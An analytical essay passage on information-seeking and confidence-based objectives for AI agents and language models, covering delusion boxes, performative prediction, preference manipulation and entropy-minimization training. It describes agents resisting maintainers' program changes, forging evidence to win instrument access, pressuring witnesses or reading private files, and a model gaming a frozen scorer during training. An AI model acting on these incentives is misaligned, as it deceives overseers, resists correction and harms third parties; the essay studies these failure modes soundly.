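Ring and Orseau conclude that the reward, goal and prediction seekers are not inherently interested in the environment, "but only in some inner value". The knowledge seeker is interested in the whole environment, and they suggest that it may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This is surprising because the knowledge seeker's score comes from its own beliefs, so it might seem the most inward-looking of the four.

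The formula for expected information gain leads to the same conclusion. If a system rigs experiment 1 to read "positive", a positive result has probability 1 under both theory A and theory B. The system learns nothing from a result it can predict with certainty, so the expected gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0. A belief-directed objective therefore doesn't reward rigging the experiment, as long as the system calculating the gain knows what it has done.

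None of the four agents in the comparison, however, has a fully outcome-directed objective, because even the goal seeker's goal is a pattern in its observations. A robot that valued having goods on shelves, rather than seeing them there, would have no use for a box that printed pictures of full shelves. Hibbard gives the example of judging the happiness of pet dogs that are out of sight, probably in the kitchen. The judgment relies on a mental model of the world rather than current observations, so Hibbard has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model less accurate. Ring and Orseau's result therefore favors belief-directed objectives over objectives computed from observations, but not over objectives computed from states of the world.

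The result is consistent with the equivalence between information gain and a reward for correct guesses. Under the logarithmic score, the system is rewarded for guessing which theory is true, and nothing it prints on its own display will help with that. A prediction seeker does use the box, because it earns points for guessing its next observation, which it can write for itself.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

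Ring and Orseau first assume that nothing can harm the agents. They then assume that the agent's program is stored in the environment, which can read and change it. For comparison, they add a survival agent that scores one point for each step at which its original program is intact.

The reward seeker now resembles the survival agent. The box provides full reward for as long as the agent exists, so its only remaining risk is losing the program that operates the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically in a simple case with two possible programs. The goal and prediction seekers face a conflict, because they need information from the world to stay safe and using the box cuts it off. A goal seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

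The knowledge seeker has to protect its program too, since a damaged agent can't choose what to investigate. But staying intact has no value to it unless it also learns something, so it doesn't aim only to survive. Ring and Orseau say it behaves as expected but is "somewhat more timorous".

How cautious a knowledge seeker is depends on what it still has to learn. If it has time for only one more reading, it can take a safe one with the weak instrument, worth 0.029 bits, or try for a strong one, worth 0.531 bits, at the risk that the environment will delete it before it sees the result. The strong reading is the better choice unless the risk is above about 94%. A survival agent would take the safe reading at any level of risk. If the knowledge seeker had many useful experiments left, it would lose more information by being deleted, so it would accept less risk.

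The people who maintain a knowledge seeker are part of its environment, and some of them may want to change its program. If the system expected to learn less after the change, it would have a reason to prevent it, and this self-protection would be less welcome than honesty about evidence.

### Noise and information

Ring and Orseau assume the environment is a deterministic program, which always gives the same response to the same series of actions. An observation can then be hard to predict only because the agent doesn't know which program is running. Their knowledge seeker chooses actions that lead to observations it can't predict, which is a good way to learn in such an environment.

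Real instruments are noisy, which gives an observation a second way to be unpredictable. An agent predicts an observation e by averaging over its hypotheses:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's probability for hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. As Aslanides explains, ξ(e) can be low because the agent is uncertain which hypothesis is true, or because the hypotheses themselves treat the observation as random. An agent that only seeks low values of ξ(e) can't distinguish these cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent in deterministic environments but differ in noisy ones.

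Noise also removes the entropy seeker's reason to avoid the delusion box. If the box can toss eight coins and print the results, it offers 8 bits of unpredictability at every step, compared with 1 bit from experiment 1. An entropy seeker would choose the box and learn nothing about A and B.

An entropy-seeking agent can choose an action that teaches it nothing, even without a noise source. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action produces a signal that identifies the world with probability 0.1. The second produces the same signal in both worlds with probability 0.5. If either action produces no signal, the world ends and the agent sees nothing. The agent's score has no term for seeing nothing, so the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, and the agent picks the second.

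Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the objective by replacing entropy with information gain. Their agent's expected score is

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what one hypothesis predicts and what the agent predicts overall. In experiment 1, theory A predicts a positive result with probability 0.9, B predicts it with 0.1, and the agent's overall figure is 0.5. Each theory is 0.53 bits away from the overall prediction, so the average is 0.53. For a coin toss, all three figures are 0.5 and every divergence is zero, however many coins the box tosses. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

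Aslanides, Leike and Hutter observe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that knowledge seekers differ from the standard reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in their utility functions. Both kinds of agent plan ahead and choose actions in the same way.

Aslanides ran the simulations in which noise captured two entropy seekers in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The noise source was next to the starting tile and drew its signals at random from a set so large that each signal was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring.

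Aslanides also compared the agents in a maze without this source, where the only randomness came from a tile that dispensed a reward 75% of the time. The table gives the average share of the maze that each agent had visited after 200 steps. In the broad model, each tile is a separate unknown, while in the narrow model there is exactly one dispenser and only its location is unknown.

| Agent | Broad model | Narrow model |
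|---|---|---|
| Information seeker | 99% | 77% |
| Entropy seeker with a bounded score | 87% | 66% |
| Entropy seeker with an unbounded score | 73% | 66% |

Under the narrow model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. Every action is then worth zero to the information seeker, so it wanders at random. The entropy seekers stay on the dispenser because it is the only thing they still can't predict. They collected more reward than an agent that was seeking reward, which Aslanides could not explain. Anyone watching their movements could easily have mistaken them for reward seekers.

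### Where the protection fails

The results about knowledge seekers assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in the set-up. Without it, an agent can corrupt its evidence unknowingly. Suppose a system can switch on a feature that makes an instrument print "positive" every time, but it believes the feature makes readings 99% accurate. It will expect 0.92 bits of information from the instrument with the feature on, and will prefer that to experiment 1. It won't discover its mistake from the readings, because it gives ten identical readings in a row a probability of 0.9 and will take a long run of positives as strong evidence for A.

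The argument also depends on memory. In Ring and Orseau's model, the score is a function of the agent's whole history, including every program it has sent to the box, so the agent can't mistake its own writing for new evidence. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. Suppose a system rigs experiment 1 to read "positive" and then loses the record of having done so. After two readings it gives theory A a probability of 0.988, whichever theory is true. It seems to have gained 0.90 bits, more than the 0.74 it could expect from two unrigged readings.

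Whether a system would do this on purpose depends on how it scores the plan. If it uses what it knows now, the rigged readings provide no information. If it uses how confident it will be after forgetting that it rigged them, the plan scores higher than honest investigation. Both methods use the system's own probabilities, and a designer could easily implement the second while intending the first.

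A third weakness appears when a system estimates information gain instead of calculating it, as the generator proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2025 would. Suppose the generator considers experiment 1 and a thousand worthless experiments, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The largest of the thousand errors is typically about 0.65 bits, more than experiment 1 is worth, so a system that always chose the highest estimate would pick a worthless experiment more often than not. Sampling in proportion to the estimates does even worse in this example. If negative estimates count as zero, the estimates for the worthless experiments total about 80 bits, so the generator proposes experiment 1 less than 1% of the time.

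Some of the options the estimator overrates could be corrupted sources. It learns how useful a rigged instrument is only if its training includes rigged instruments, and simulations of ordinary laboratory work may not include any.

The maze experiments provide some indirect evidence that approximations can mislead a seeker. The agents planned by sampling possible futures, which requires a value for the highest score an agent could receive. One entropy seeker's score has no upper limit because it grows as events become rarer, so the program had to use a guess. Aslanides suggests that too low a guess would lead the agent to chase ever less likely events, and that too high a guess would make its planning close to random. This may explain why the agent explored only 73% of the maze under the broad model. Although this agent sought entropy rather than information, a flawed estimate could mislead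 an information seeker too.

### Corrupting a source and extending it

Even where the protection holds, it covers corrupting an evidence source (weakening the link between its readings and the target variable) but not extending one (strengthening the link or adding a new one). If the delusion box overwrites half of the readings from experiment 1 with coin tosses, without marking which, the expected gain drops from 0.53 bits to 0.12. No program for the box can raise the gain above 0.53 bits, because the box has only the original reading to work with. Interference outside the box can add new information, for example by replacing a poor instrument with a better one. The control-incentive test picks out the instrument in both cases, so it does not distinguish repair from sabotage.

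People can be sources too. Suppose a witness knows which theory is true but is reluctant to say.

| What the system does | Chance of hearing "A" if A is true | Chance of hearing "A" if B is true | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks politely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| Presses the witness until they are candid | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Presses the witness until they say "A" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
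| Writes the statement itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An information seeker would avoid leading questions and forced confessions, as a good investigator does. But it would use threats if it expected them to produce the truth. The objective distinguishes the second row from the third only by how much the answer reveals, not by what the witness goes through.

Sealed records are a simpler case. If a hospital's confidential files contain the result of experiment 1, opening them is worth 0.53 bits, the same as running the experiment. The patients' wish for privacy does not change this value. Once the system has read the files, it has no reason to preserve them for anyone else if it can remember their contents.

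Some experiments are more revealing because they are more harmful. A high dose of a drug may distinguish between two theories about how it works far better than a low dose. Suppose the high dose gives a strong reading but kills the subject, while low doses give weak readings and leave the subject alive for more. An information seeker would count the death only as a loss of later readings. In this example, eighteen weak readings yield less information than one strong one, so the seeker would have no reason to spare a subject who could provide only eighteen.

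Results about caution in exploring agents concern harm to the agent itself, so they don't help here. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study reward learners that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trap cuts off future evidence. That gives it no reason to avoid a trial that ruins someone else's life but leaves the system free to continue.

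The argument against self-deception also doesn't extend to other people's evidence. A system that would never forge a reading for itself might forge one to show the manager who decides whether it gets the strong instrument. The system would learn nothing about A and B from the forgery, but the access it gained would be worth 0.53 bits.

A well-informed information seeker with an intact memory has little reason to fake its results, although that is the most natural reading of Bengio and colleagues' warning about tampering with "the sources of information gain". It has much more reason to open files, pressure a witness or run a high-dose trial, all of which would give it genuine information.

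## Learning a fact or fixing it in place

Opening a file or questioning a witness reveals a fact that already holds. If a system can change the fact it wants to know, it can also become certain by bringing the fact about. Someone who wants to know whether a gate is open can look at it or shut it. A system can't change a law of nature, so it can become certain of one only by investigating.

### A coin and a lever

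Suppose a coin is hidden under a cup, with equal chances of heads and tails. A system can read a sensor that is right 80% of the time, or push a lever that leaves the coin heads up with probability 0.95, regardless of how it lay before. A reading makes the system 80% sure of one side, which cuts its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72. A push makes it 95% sure of heads, which cuts its uncertainty to 0.29. The system would need five independent readings to reduce its uncertainty more than one push does.

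Pushing the lever is more useful than taking a reading if the target variable is how the coin lies now, but it is useless if the target is how the coin lay originally, because the coin ends up the same way whichever side was up before. The push also destroys the evidence, since later readings would show only what the lever did. An objective about the original state therefore gives the system a reason to take its readings first and to keep people away from the lever until it has finished.

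The choice of formula also matters, because the two forms of expected information gain agree only when the action doesn't change the target. When the gain is initial uncertainty minus final uncertainty, the push scores 0.71 bits. Mutual information counts only what the system learns from an observation, so the push scores zero, and it also reduces the next reading's score from 0.28 bits to 0.06. A system that adds up mutual information would do better to toss the coin again between readings, and its total would then have no upper limit because each toss creates a new fact to learn.

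| Plan | Information about the original state | Uncertainty removed about the present state | Total information from readings about the state at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Push | 0 | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| Push, then read | 0 | 0.77 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Read, toss again, read | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.56 bits |

The earlier proof that no experiment favours an answer in advance assumed that running the experiment doesn't make the answer more likely. The push breaks that assumption by raising the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.95. The system still has no preference for heads as such. It favours whichever side it can make more likely, so if another lever left the coin tails up with probability 0.96, it would push that one instead.

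Rewarding the system for accurate beliefs also favours the push. A failed instrument makes a system overconfident, but a belief of 0.95 in heads is correctly calibrated after the push. The expected logarithmic score is −0.29 after the push, compared with −0.72 after a reading.

The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would score the push at zero, because nothing it proposes can change the theories in its simulations. This gives some protection, but it doesn't stop a system from destroying something to learn about it. If the "theory" is that perch live in a certain lake, draining the lake would settle the question but would also wipe out any perch there.

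### Agents trained to avoid surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested a related objective in games and simulations. It gave an agent no task and rewarded it for reaching familiar states. The reward at each step was log p(s), where s is the new state and p comes from a model fitted to the states the agent has already visited in that episode. If a coin had shown heads in nine of the last ten steps, heads would now earn log₂ 0.9, or −0.15, and tails would earn −3.32. Heads would earn more only because the agent had seen it more often.

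Berseth and colleagues chose environments that grow disordered unless an agent intervenes. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up until they fill the board, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and matched an agent trained to survive. In two scenarios based on the video game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots braced themselves at the edge of a cliff and kept their balance on a pedestal while objects hit them. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff, and in Tetris they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

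The agents could also accept surprise now to have less of it later. In a maze with pursuers, the best policy was to search for the doors to a safe room, even though the doors' positions changed every time and searching for them was surprising. The agent needed an extra bonus for exploring to find this plan.

In one variation that bears on direction of fit, Berseth and colleagues started the agent's history with a picture of a Tetris board they had chosen, such as a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the falling blocks to resemble it. Its model of which states were likely had become an instruction about which states to produce, as the record kept by Anscombe's detective would if the shopper used it as a shopping list.

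SMiRL rewards familiarity, not knowledge, and an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can keep things familiar by not looking. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a world with one empty room and one room of moving particles that the agent could freeze. The other test environments were a Doom arena with approaching monsters and a room with a bouncing box. The agents learned a model that kept track of objects out of sight, and Rhinehart and colleagues compared several rewards computed from the model's beliefs.

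| What the reward measured | What the agent tended to do |
|---|---|
| Familiarity of its observations (SMiRL) | Hid from the moving objects |
| Information gained from each observation | Found the objects and watched them, but left them alone |
| Certainty of its current belief | Shot monsters in the Doom arena, with limited success |
| Closeness of its current belief to its average belief so far | Found the objects, then froze or shot them |

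The coin example explains much of this pattern. An agent rewarded for certainty benefits from a settled world however it became settled, so shooting a monster works like pushing the lever. An agent rewarded for information gain needs something left to learn, and a frozen particle offers very little. Another agent, rewarded for a combination of information gain and familiar beliefs, pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement kept supplying information. They also point out that an information-seeking agent might cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, which would be like tossing the coin again.

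These were small simulated worlds, with three training runs for each method. But Rhinehart and colleagues warned, based on these results, that without safeguards, an agent whose objective is to keep its beliefs stable might trap or destroy living things, and several such robots might learn to disable one another. The same objective can be useful when people want stability. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small SMiRL reward to an energy-management task, and simulated energy use became more consistent.

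More recent work tries to combine rewards for learning with rewards for control. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), an agent trained on information gain fixated on walls that moved at random and seldom reached its goal. Such noise yields no true information gain, but the agent estimated that it did. Agents generally did as well or better when the reward also included empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will observe.

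Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, wanted one objective that would suit two very different grids. In one, the agent should catch butterflies that move at random. The other is a still maze, where an agent that only avoids surprise has no reason to move. Their objective is

U = I(θ; S′) − λ · H(S′ | θ)

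Here θ stands for the rules by which the environment changes, S′ is the next state, and λ is a weight. The first term is the information that the next state gives about the rules, and the second penalizes randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules.

With the figures from experiment 1 and λ = 0.5, an unexplored area scores 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.30. A quiet, familiar room scores 0, so the agent explores. Once it knows the rules, the same area scores −0.23 and the agent leaves for the quiet room. The rules are fixed, so the information term can only reward learning about them. The preference for quiet comes entirely from the penalty, which Furutanpey and Dustdar added deliberately.

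### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can influence an outcome without controlling it directly if people act on what the system tells them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a prediction can also make itself false.

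In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that a reward for long-term accuracy could favour a more predictable world. They also described a problem that arises even for a system that only tries to answer correctly. Several answers might each come true if the system gave them, so it could choose which one to make true. Suppose Greaves's Bob, whose chance of clearing a chasm equals his credence that he will, believes whatever the system tells him. Any forecast from 0 to 1 would then match his actual chance once he heard it. Scoring the forecast for accuracy would push it to 0 or 1, without favouring a safe landing over a fall.

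The 2025 paper requires every question to have a single valid probability, and it would reject questions with contradictory conditions because any answer to them would pass. Bob's question isn't contradictory, and for each forecast q, there is only one probability that he succeeds after hearing q. But that probability always equals q, so this kind of uniqueness doesn't determine which forecast to give.

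Influence over outcomes can even make an inaccurate forecast score best. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin has its own lean μ, and it also responds to the announced chance of heads q with strength ε:

chance of heads = 0.5 + μ + ε(q − 0.5)

The forecast that matches the chance it produces is μ/(1 − ε) above one half, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε) above one half. The table sets both μ and ε to 0.2.

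| Announced chance of heads | Resulting chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

A forecaster who starts at 0.70 and keeps updating to the last observed frequency will announce 0.74, then 0.748, and settle at 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable. A forecaster scored on the outcomes that its own announcements produce would score better by announcing 0.83. That is almost seven points above the resulting frequency, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

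In 2026, Bengio and colleagues distinguished between forecasting the effects of one's own answers, which an honest predictor may do, and choosing an answer for its effects, which it must not do. In this example, the first leads to 0.75 and the second to 0.83. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent the second.

Sometimes no forecast matches the outcome it causes. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts can make themselves wrong. Economists answered in the 1950s that some forecast will match, and a survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that this requires outcomes to vary continuously with the forecast. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that continuity fails when people act only once a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a city sends patrols to a street only if the forecast risk of burglary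 is above one half, and patrols cut the risk from 0.7 to 0.2. Any forecast above one half leads to a risk of 0.2, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 0.7, so no forecast matches the resulting risk.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can still be calibrated, meaning that announced probabilities match observed frequencies. For the street, the forecaster could announce a figure just above one half 40% of the time and just below it otherwise, and burglaries would happen half the time. But Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, as with the forecast of 0.5 for Bob, and that a forecaster can score better by steering. Asking only for calibration removes the pressure to steer, but the resulting forecasts may be useless.

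### Preferences that change when someone asks about them

Human opinions and preferences fall between the law of nature and the coin. They exist at least partly before anyone asks about them, but asking can change them. Suppose a person is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. A questionnaire gets a true answer 80% of the time. A long conversation always reveals what the person thinks at the end, but it turns half of initial opponents into supporters. A campaign that asks nothing leaves the person in favour with probability 0.95, whatever their initial opinion.

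| What the system does | Information about the opinion before contact | Uncertainty removed about the opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a questionnaire | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Holds the conversation | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Runs the campaign | 0 | 0.71 bits |

An objective about the later opinion favours persuasion, as with the coin. If the target is the earlier opinion instead, the campaign is worthless, but the conversation is still better than the questionnaire because it provides better evidence. The conversation also changes some people's minds. The system gains nothing from those changes, but nothing in its objective counts against them.

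Sometimes there is no earlier fact to learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child decides the answer by choosing whom to ask. In that case the child can't be learning a fact about the world, because the fact would have to make "banker" correct if the child asks the mother and "doctor" correct if it asks the father.

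Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its conclusions depend only on facts about the environment. A weaker property, unriggability, requires that the agent's actions not change the expected conclusion. This is the same kind of identity as the one showing that no experiment favours an answer in advance, but it doesn't stop the agent from manipulating what it learns. In their example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if the other colour wins. Either way, the probability that it will want white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

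They also trained agents on a small grid where money was worth 10 points to a banker and a stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them, stayed officially undecided and took the money. It expected 4.9 points by its own estimate but earned −0.1 by the parents' standard. Another agent knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It went to its mother to hear the answer before collecting the money and earned 9.5 points, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.

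These agents were maximizing reward. An agent seeking information would not have the same reason to avoid the parents, and it might still ask the pointless question. Under the child's learning rule, hearing the mother's answer moves the probability of "banker" from 0.5 to 1. The agent gains one bit if the objective measures the fall in uncertainty about the career, but nothing if it measures mutual information, because the agent could already predict her answer.

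A designer could fix the target by date, or by a counterfactual question about what someone would have wanted without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why choosing a date is difficult. In one example, a user dislikes conspiracy content but would come to value it after seeing some. The first exposure scores −100 by the user's original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by the new ones. A system that maximizes total satisfaction, measured by the user's preferences at each step, will therefore change those preferences whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning over fewer steps would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that scores well immediately but reduces trust later.

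Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, such as using the person's original preferences, their final ones or those they would have had without the AI. Each either permits influence that people might not want or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. Their system tries to satisfy preferences. An information seeker only tries to learn them, but the designer of an information seeker still has to specify whose preferences it should learn, and as of when. If the target is what a user wanted in January, the system has no incentive to change the user's mind in June, or to find out whether the user's mind has changed without its influence.

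## When a system can raise its confidence directly

A system that pushes the lever becomes certain by changing the coin. If something could change the system's probabilities directly, the system could become certain without touching or looking at the coin.

The arguments about idealized agents don't cover systems that can raise their confidence directly, because those agents change their beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to what they observe. A neural network's probabilities come from adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in whatever way raises a score. If that score is the network's own confidence, training can raise it without any new evidence.

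Since 2025, several research groups have deliberately trained language models this way to avoid relying on correct answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest questions.

### Rewards computed from a model's own probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, its weights produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one using those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Confidence methods use the model's own probabilities instead, for example by averaging the negative entropy over the n tokens of an answer:

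r = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the set of probabilities from which the program picked token t. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. The highest possible reward is 0, for an answer in which the model was certain of every token. If the model was split evenly between two tokens at one step in ten and certain at the rest, the reward is −0.1 bits.

The same weights produce both the answer and the probabilities that score it. Training can therefore raise the reward by favouring answers the model was already confident about, or by making it more confident in whatever it writes.

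Two other rewards work similarly. Self-certainty measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. Majority voting samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one.

### Improvements without correct answers

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without solutions, using self-certainty as the only reward. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used negative entropy on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups also trained the same models with correct answers for comparison.

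| Model and test | Before training | Confidence reward | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen, mathematics | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen, programming | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Qwen, average of five mathematics tests | 24.9% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Llama, average of the same five tests | 19.6% | 19.9% | 25.6% |

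The Qwen models improved at mathematics nearly as much as they did when training used correct answers. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained also improved at programming, which it was not trained on. Llama hardly improved, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that its confidence was a poor guide to correctness because it was weaker at mathematics to begin with. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a Qwen model on predicting a person's values from that person's other statements. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% afterwards.

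Agarwal and colleagues also raised confidence without training. At each token, their program adjusted the model's output scores to reduce the entropy, then picked a token from the sharpened probabilities. On a test of scientific programming, this increased the share of main problems that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model solved from 4.6% to 10.7%. The adjustment never changes which token is most likely and only makes the model less likely to pick a different one.

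### Why sharpening can help

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculation for majority voting to explain where the improvements come from if the reward carries no information about the right answers. If each round of training fully optimised the reward, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous round's model. Real updates go only part of the way, but the leading answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as the same answer stays in the lead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that it holds whether or not the leading answer is correct.

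Under Bayes' rule, a positive result in experiment 1 multiplies the odds of theory A by nine. Majority voting also multiplies the odds of the favourite answer, but without any experimental result. The favourite's probability rises every time, which breaks the rule that a system can't expect its probability for an answer to rise.

Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers. On each, it gives the answer it favours a probability of 0.6, and that answer is right 60% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. The table shows what happens if each round multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by nine. The last column gives the value the model would place on running experiment 1 to check its answer.

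| Rounds of training | Probability of the favourite | Confidence (negative entropy) | Average logarithmic score | Sampled answers that are right | Expected information gain from experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 52% | 0.51 bits |
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.36 | −1.61 | 59% | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.07 | −2.78 | 60% | 0.02 bits |

The share of right answers rises because the model picks its second choice less often. A test that counts right answers would show an improvement, even though the model's probabilities have become much less accurate. The share can't go above 60%, since the training provides no information about which first choices are wrong. The model also ends up assigning almost no value to the experiment that could correct it.

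Experiments on single problems fit this account. In one study, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements in mathematics, logic and programming from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

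Part of the improvement may come from better instruction-following rather than better reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards and attributed the early gains mainly to instruction-following. Models that already followed instructions well improved little.

### When confidence and correctness separate

The calculation predicts that accuracy will level off, but in longer experiments it often fell. In most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose for about 20 updates and then declined, eventually to below where it had started. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Models are usually uncertain at these points, so rewarding low entropy discourages such words.

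He and colleagues compared training on majority-vote answers with training on correct answers, using about 17,000 problems. The two did equally well at first, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also tuned the settings of five different confidence rewards, and nearly all of the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The main runs by Zhao and colleagues lasted only 58 updates, and Agarwal and colleagues stopped theirs early based on a validation set, so their successes are compatible with these collapses.

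Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a model that is repeating itself can easily predict the next token. When Zhao and colleagues gave an entropy reward to a model with 1.5 billion weights, it eventually printed the same character whatever the question. Its high confidence was only about what it would print next, which had nothing to do with mathematics.

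He and colleagues also found that training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. In one experiment, they chose 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers but still improved on two other mathematics tests. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) connects collapse to the way training on one task affects others, and finds that, in one type of network, collapse becomes more likely as the number of tasks grows. A bonus that prevented the collapse did not restore accuracy.

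The outcome also depends on what the model knows at the start. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards of this kind produced lasting improvements in models whose earlier training had covered the subject well. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), Llama3.1-8B collapsed immediately under every such reward tested. Designers can add safeguards, such as stepping in when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

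Zhao and colleagues tested whether it helps to measure confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of each answer. This text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, so it scored highly, while accuracy collapsed. Scoring answers with the current version of the model avoided the problem in the same experiment. The model trained this way was also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than a model trained on correct answers.

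This result complicates the idea that a fixed rule keeps beliefs accurate. The frozen copy couldn't raise its own confidence, but the model in training wrote the text that the copy scored, much as an agent with a delusion box writes its own observations. A fixed rule keeps beliefs accurate only if the evidence comes from a source the system doesn't control, or if the rule accounts for what the system has done.

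### Rewards for moving towards a known answer

Another group of methods also calculates rewards from a model's beliefs, but checks them against an answer that the trainer knows. They train models to gather information over several turns, by asking questions or searching documents. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the reward for each turn is

log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

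where bₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after turn t. A move from even odds to 0.9 earns 0.85 bits if it favours the true theory and loses 2.32 if it favours the false one, whereas a confidence reward would rise by 0.53 bits either way.

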